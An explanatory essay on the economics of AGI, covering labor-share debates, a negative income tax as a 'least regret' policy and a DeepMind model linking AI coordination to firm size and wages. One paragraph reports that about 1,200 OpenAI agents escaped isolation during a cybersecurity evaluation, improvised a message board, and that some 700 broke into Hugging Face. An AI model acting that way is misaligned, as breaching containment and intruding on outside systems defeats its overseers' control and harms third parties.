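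Trammell also doubts that the long stability of the labor share is strong evidence about what would happen under AGI. Even a highly automated factory relies on people who made its machines, dug up its materials or wrote its software. When economists trace American computer and electronic products through the whole supply chain, about half of their value still goes to labor. AGI could remove people from an entire chain, which two centuries of partial automation have not done.

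Imas agrees that increasing variety could push the labor share to zero. He says that economists lack the data to tell which account is right, and calls for a "Manhattan Project for data". Economists do not know how demand for most products responds to price, and their records of which tasks make up each job are poor. He criticizes O*NET, the task database behind Public First's estimate for Google, as low in quality and rarely updated. He also wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a service with and without a human doing one of its tasks. That would help with the doctor example, but surveys cannot measure demand for products that do not exist yet, which is the main point of Trammell's objection.

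For this reason, Imas puts little trust in any one economist's forecast, including his own. His example is David Ricardo, who first welcomed the machines of the Industrial Revolution and then feared they would leave workers without jobs. Ricardo was right that machines would take over the jobs he knew. Imas says Ricardo would have been surprised that the employment rate among Americans of prime working age in 2026 was higher than at any time except around 2000.

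Imas would rather use prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price combines what they know. Markets are useful when different people hold different pieces of the answer, but they help less when nobody has the crucial data. Few traders will also tie up money for decades to bet on the labor share after AGI. His other method is to assume an outcome, such as a labor share of zero, and work backwards to what would cause it. That shows which data to collect but gives no probabilities. Varian said that wages would probably rise, and readers could later check whether he was right, but they can't check Imas in that way.

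### The policies under comparison

Governments may have to act on economic disruption from AI before they have the data. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) compares eleven policies for managing that disruption on four criteria: welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, feasibility, and durability across scenarios. Julian Jacobs is an economist and research scientist at DeepMind.

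A longer technical paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, considers 24 policies on labor, welfare and taxation across a range of futures, from a mild shock in which people need time to change jobs to a theoretical limit at which human labor is no longer needed. An automated system of several AI agents evaluates the policies. The paper recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

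In decision theory, regret is how much better the best available choice would have turned out than the choice made. One common rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores in this table are invented to illustrate the rule and do not come from DeepMind.

| Policy | Score after a mild shock | Score with almost no jobs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | 9 | 2 | 7 |
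| Universal basic income | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Negative income tax | 7 | 7 | 2 |

In each future considered here, the negative income tax comes close to the best policy without being the best, so a government that knew which future was coming would choose something else.

Anthropic, a rival AI company, comes closer to choosing a policy for each scenario. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* prioritizes expanded unemployment insurance if disruption is serious but still limited. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the company would consider basic income, public investment funds and ways of sharing company equity. Each policy would fit its circumstances, but a government would have to recognize the change in time and pass new laws during a crisis.

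### How a negative income tax works

A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and shrinks gradually as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns *y* dollars receives:

payment = 12,000 − 0.5*y*

| Earnings | Payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
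| $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $35,000 | $0 | $35,000 |

Earning more always leaves people better off, although below $24,000 they keep only half of each extra dollar, before any other taxes.

This design adapts to different levels of job loss without a new law. After a mild shock, it pays only people with low earnings. If nobody has a job, everyone receives the full $12,000, which makes the scheme a universal basic income. Officials never have to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. Jacobs had earlier suggested unemployment insurance and the earned income tax credit, an American payment to low-paid workers, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. Both depend on work, since unemployment insurance usually runs out and the tax credit gives nothing to people without earnings.

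A negative income tax would also suit one of the futures that worries Imas most, in which people gradually move into worse jobs. American telephone companies took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with machines. The women who had worked as operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. Imas thinks governments respond quickly when unemployment jumps by two or three percentage points, as they did during the Covid pandemic, but may do little about a decline this gradual. A negative income tax would respond automatically, because it depends on earnings rather than on whether someone has lost a job.

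With these numbers, however, it would miss many of the people affected. An office worker whose pay falls from $60,000 to $35,000 would receive nothing. Withdrawing only 25 cents per dollar earned would extend payments to people earning up to $48,000, but many of them would have lost nothing. It would still offer little to the software engineer on $200,000 whom Patel had in mind.

Paying for the scheme is harder in the more extreme futures. In a town of 1,000 workers who each earn $50,000, payments to 100 workers who lose all their earnings would cost $1.2 million, under 3% of the $45 million that the others still earn. If 900 lose their earnings, the payments would cost $10.8 million, more than twice the $5 million left in wages, so the money would have to come from the owners of the machines. A negative income tax is a durable way of paying people, but the government can keep funding it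 only if it can tax capital.

### What AI agents can judge

AI agents can apply the same criteria to 24 policies across many scenarios, which would be tedious for a panel of economists. They can also repeat the exercise with different assumptions, so researchers can see which rankings are fragile. The method is a reasonable way to narrow down a long list.

Using more agents does not make the scores much more accurate if the agents make the same mistakes. Let each agent's score have an error with variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of:

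*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

Averaging 100 agents reduces the typical error by 90% if their errors are independent, but by only 29% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In that case, adding a thousand more agents would hardly help. High correlation is likely because agents built on similar language models have learned from much the same text. If economists have written favorably about a policy for decades, all the agents may favor it too. For the same reason, their average is a poor substitute for the prediction markets that Imas recommends, where people with separate information bet their own money.

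Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, which is a political choice that better scoring cannot settle. Suppose one policy scores 8 for welfare and 4 for feasibility, and another scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, the second wins by 6.5 to 6. If welfare counts for three-quarters of the total, the first wins by 7 to 6.25.

Researchers could test such agents by asking them to predict the results of real trials. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) draws on pilots of basic income and job guarantees that its authors helped to evaluate. But a pilot takes place in an ordinary economy, and taxpayers outside it usually provide the money. Accurate predictions about pilots would therefore give some confidence in the scores for a mild shock, but much less in those for a world without jobs. Human economists have no data from that world either. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner also have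 to reason from scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), although readers can question them about their assumptions.

The payment formula for a negative income tax shows that payments would adjust to different levels of job loss, so the case for the policy does not depend heavily on the scores. The claim that it is better than 23 alternatives depends more on the scores, which are weak evidence for it.

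### Power, firms and politics

Some of the strongest objections to this kind of policy predate the DeepMind essay. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, ask who would own the machines. They discuss basic income, but their argument applies equally to a negative income tax, since both leave people dependent on the government continuing to pay them. Welfare states developed when elites needed workers, who could strike. People whose labor has little value would lose that power. Governments could instead give citizens shares in companies, or own shares on their behalf through a public fund.

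Trammell and Ho think cash payments could work. Rich countries already support large groups who earn little from work, especially the elderly, and people could use their payments to buy shares. If dividends counted as earnings, a negative income tax would make that harder than a basic income would, because shareholders would lose 50 cents of support for each dollar of dividends.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a different problem, which concerns firms. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Suppose a firm saves $5,000 by replacing a worker, and the worker's reduced spending costs all firms together $8,000 in profit. The firm goes ahead because it bears only a tiny part of that loss, and firms as a group are $3,000 worse off. In the paper's model, only a tax on automation fully corrects this. Basic income doesn't change the firm's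 decision, because workers receive it whether or not they have a job.

A negative income tax should do slightly better because it replaces some of the income that a low-paid worker loses, but it still would not make the firm pay for the sales that others lose. The model leaves out the practical and political problems of an automation tax, including the difficulty of defining automation, so it does not show that governments should adopt one. But a company that sells AI has more to lose from an automation tax than from a payment funded by general taxation, so readers have good reason to check how DeepMind's economists treat the tax.

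*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* is skeptical of every AI company's plan for redistribution, though it praises Imas's economics as careful. It argues that people win social contracts by demanding them from the powerful, and that a plan handed down by the companies "cannot work". That is too strong a judgment on the policy itself, because workers could organize to demand a negative income tax no matter who first proposed it. The essay also argues that the public has not decided what it wants from an economy with AGI because nobody yet knows what one would look like, and this argument is harder to rebut.

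## DeepMind's model of when AGI would change the economy, October 2026

AI systems now match or beat people on many tests of coding, reasoning and professional work, yet employment and the structure of most industries have barely changed. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* (also titled *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*) that the tests measure the wrong thing, because most compare one AI model with one person. In a market, firms compete with other firms, and a firm's success depends on how well its members' skills fit together and how well they cooperate.

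Andrew Koh is a research scientist at DeepMind who also has a post at Columbia University. He, Imas and Legg give the mathematics in a working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). They stress that their scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Uneven skills and the size of firms

The paper's main example is an invented economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both. The coordinators also have a coordination score of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else.

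A firm's competence depends on the average skills of its members, *a* for coding and *b* for writing:

competence = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This average, the harmonic mean, stays low if either skill is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5, although no member's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so adding copies doesn't raise competence in this way. An AI can therefore score higher than every person working alone but lower than a human team.

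In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist and what limits their size. He answered that buying things in a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a price, and that a firm avoids them by organizing the work itself. Organizing also has costs, without which one firm could employ everybody. These costs rise as the firm grows, and it stops growing when running one more activity inside would cost as much as buying it outside.

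Imas and colleagues model the costs inside the firm. People lose information when they hand over work, they have limited attention, and they pursue their own aims. For a firm with *m* members and average coordination *c*:

output per member = competence × e^(1.75*m* ÷ (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the burden of coordination, which keeps growing with size if *c* is below 1. Output per member is highest at:

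best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

With coordination of 0.75, the best size for a firm is six members. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. When coordination is 1 or higher, a larger firm always produces more per member. Competence does not appear in this formula, so more skilled agents make a firm more productive without making it larger.

### Four levels of AI

In the example, firms can rent any number of copies of a single AI model for 1 each. Firms sell to a deep market, where buyers will take any quantity at 0.30 per unit before AI arrives, and to a niche market with limited demand. Anyone who stops working gets an outside income of 0.25.

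Minimal AGI at least matches the average person working alone in both competence and coordination, but crosses neither of the higher thresholds. Supercompetent AI beats every person at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. Superintelligence crosses both thresholds and also coordinates better than any person. The table shows the cases the paper works out and groups coders and writers as specialists.

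| Level | AI competence, coordination | AI firms in the deep market | People employed | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | none | 14 | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69, 0.78 | about 7 copies each | 14 | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent | 12, 0.78 | about 7 copies each | 14 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69, 1.60 | one giant firm | about 13 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
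| Superintelligence | 12, 1.05 | one giant firm | 12 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With supercompetent AI, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, even though they would come last in any individual test, because they raise the output of a whole team of skilled AI copies that cooperate badly. Once AI coordinates well by itself, the coordinators lose this advantage and are the first to lose their jobs. Specialists keep working in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to use its full advantage.

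All twelve specialists still have jobs under superintelligence, but they earn 0.27, barely more than the outside income. The authors say this describes an economy around the threshold, and that they do not consider what happens to employment if AI improves further.

The result also depends on the low outside income. In two other examples, that income is 1, and much weaker AI displaces every specialist. In one, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, and a firm that mixes people and AI gradually cuts its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of workers). In the other, AI skills stay at 4 while coordination rises. At about 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than human firms, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero at once. The AI isn't better than the best people at anything in either example.

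### Why pay falls before employment

In a post about the essay, Imas wrote that AI will probably affect wages before it affects market structure or employment. The arrival of minimal AGI in the 14-person economy shows how that could happen.

Before AI, a balanced team of three coders and three writers produces 13.8 units per person, worth 4.13 at a price of 0.30 per unit. (Adding coordinators raises specialists' pay slightly, to 4.15.) A firm of seven AI copies produces only 4.95 units per copy, but each copy costs 1, so a unit costs about 0.20. Firms can rent as many copies as they want, and competition pushes the price down from 0.30 to about 0.20. The human team produces as much as before, but its output is now worth only 2.78 per person.

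Specialists can do slightly better by joining AI firms, where each of them replaces 2.90 copies:

5 ÷ 1.69 − 0.03 × ln 8 ≈ 2.90

The first term compares the average of a specialist's two skills with the skill of a copy. The second subtracts a small amount because specialists coordinate slightly worse than the AI. Since a copy costs 1, a specialist earns 2.90, which is 30% less than before. Nobody stops working, because 2.90 is still far above 0.25.

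The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 put the 30% fall in its headline, *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). The figure matches the paper, but it depends on the numbers chosen for the model, especially the price of computing. Specialists' pay is 2.90 times the cost of a copy, so they would earn 1.45 if a copy cost 0.50, a fall of 65%, and 4.06 if it cost 1.40, a fall of 2%.

The outlet also reports the firm of seven copies, which is likewise calculated rather than measured. It follows from the 1.75 in the formula and the coordination score of 0.78, the average of the 14 invented people. Replacing 1.75 with 1 gives a best size of about four copies, and replacing it with 3 gives about thirteen.

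The order of events also depends on the outside income. If everyone could earn 3 elsewhere, all twelve specialists would leave as soon as minimal AGI arrived. In Varian's terms, labor supply in the model is fixed as long as pay stays above the outside income, so only wages fall. Real employers often stop hiring before they cut anyone's pay. The studies that Imas and colleagues cite suggest this is happening to beginners. Junior employment in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7% to 19%, depending on the study, while starting wages have fallen by 4.2%.

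The link between pay and the cost of computing is better supported than the order of events. Restrepo (2025), whose work with Acemoglu on robots Varian had used, concludes that in the long run under AGI, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce human work, and labor's share of GDP converges to zero. Both models mainly require that AI can do the work and firms can copy it. Imas's relational sector would be an exception, because a copy is not a full substitute for a person there.

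### The experiment with 100 people

The claim that people have uneven skills has some experimental support. According to 新智元, the DeepMind team tested 100 people in mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one subject hardly predicted their score in another. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

These are measurements, unlike the seven copies and the 30% pay cut, but the working paper does not describe the experiment. The press account does not say whether the pairs worked together or the researchers combined their separate scores. If the researchers combined the scores, the 32% leaves out the losses from cooperating, which are half of the model.

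The size of the gain is plausible. In a large crowd of the paper's coders and writers, half of all random pairs would be complementary. Average competence would be 3.4 for random pairs and 5 for matched ones, a gain of 47%. The other finding is more surprising, because psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Short tests, or participants of similar overall ability, could have hidden that pattern.

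### How well AI agents coordinate

For large firms in the model, total output grows roughly in proportion to the number of members raised to the power *c*. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord from September 2026 that put *c* between 0.48 and 0.68 for groups of AI agents, which means that doubling the number of agents raises output by 39% to 60%. By this measure, AI is far below the threshold of 1, and the formula for the best firm size gives all-AI firms of two to four copies.

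Comparing AI with people is harder because the human scores of 0.75 and 0.97 are invented, and the paper gives no measurement of people on the same scale. Nobody can therefore say whether today's agents coordinate well enough to count as minimal AGI. According to the paper, Ord's estimates also probably understate the value of AI teams, because they ignore how much faster a large group can finish a job.

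Coordination may depend on how people organize the agents as well as on the underlying model. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, draws on a catalog of failures from 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems and finds that nearly all of the failures fit the problems that any organization has to solve. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes one possible remedy, in which agents bid for the chance to act, gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and gradually specialize. If such rules work well, a company could raise its coordination score a good deal without a better model, and a test of the model alone would not detect the improvement.

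In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation improvised a message board, and some 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a failure because the agents were not doing their assigned tasks, but it could also be read as evidence that agents can cooperate, since hundreds of them organized a joint operation without a manager. Their model's coordination score combines the ability to cooperate with the willingness to do assigned work, and AI could improve at one without the other.

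AI might also transform the economy without much coordination among agents. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to such coordination, and most of the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for longer. Imas and colleagues use his remarks as evidence that coordination is still poor, but also suggest progress may not need it. According to 新智元, Sol Messing, who works on evaluation at DeepMind, praises the paper but says another obstacle is that current models do not keep learning on the job and get confused when given more and more background text.

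### Identical copies, competitive markets and slow adoption

How well human teams are protected under minimal AGI depends heavily on the assumption that every AI copy is the same. Suppose firms could rent two models, one with the coders' skills and one with the writers', each with coordination of 0.78 and a cost of 1. Each would score 1.8 alone, hardly more than the single model's 1.69. Together they would have a competence of 5, and a human specialist would replace only about 0.93 of a copy. Specialists' pay would then fall by 77% instead of 30%. Companies already sell models with different strengths, so this case may be more realistic than the paper's.

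The model also assumes competitive markets. Every firm, including the giant one, breaks even because a rival could enter and replace it. A real company in that position might keep its prices high. Firms in the model can also rent unlimited computing at a fixed price, but a few companies, including Google, control much of the real supply. If those companies charged more than their costs, wages would fall less and the companies would keep the difference as profit. The model therefore cannot show how much AI companies would gain, which matters for any policy that relies on taxing capital. Imas and colleagues do accept that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over.

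The model leaves out the second half of Coase's theory. AI agents could also make it cheaper to find suppliers and negotiate contracts, which would favor smaller firms that buy more from each other. In 2025, DeepMind researchers including Julian Jacobs described a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise them. They expected it to emerge without a plan and to be closely connected to the human economy, so a failure among the agents could spread. If trade between agents improves faster than cooperation within firms, AI could break up large companies before it creates giant ones.

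Slow adoption is a simpler explanation for the puzzle that opens the essay. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, AI use had spread well ahead of its effects, and many firms have not reorganized around it. There are no such delays in the model, where firms adopt AI as soon as it is profitable, coders move between markets without retraining, and no union or professional body resists.

Startups that have used AI from the beginning could help distinguish between the two explanations. They employ 25% fewer people than other startups founded at the same time, and Imas and colleagues take this as a sign that better AI skills lead to smaller firms. But firm size in the model includes AI copies, so a startup with 15 employees and 500 agents would count as very large. The evidence is incomplete without the number of agents at each startup.

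The thresholds in DeepMind's model have no dates. In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published scenarios with figures for growth and unemployment in 2030, and official statistics will show which scenario was closest. A stable labor market in 2030 would be consistent with DeepMind's model if AI agents still coordinated badly.
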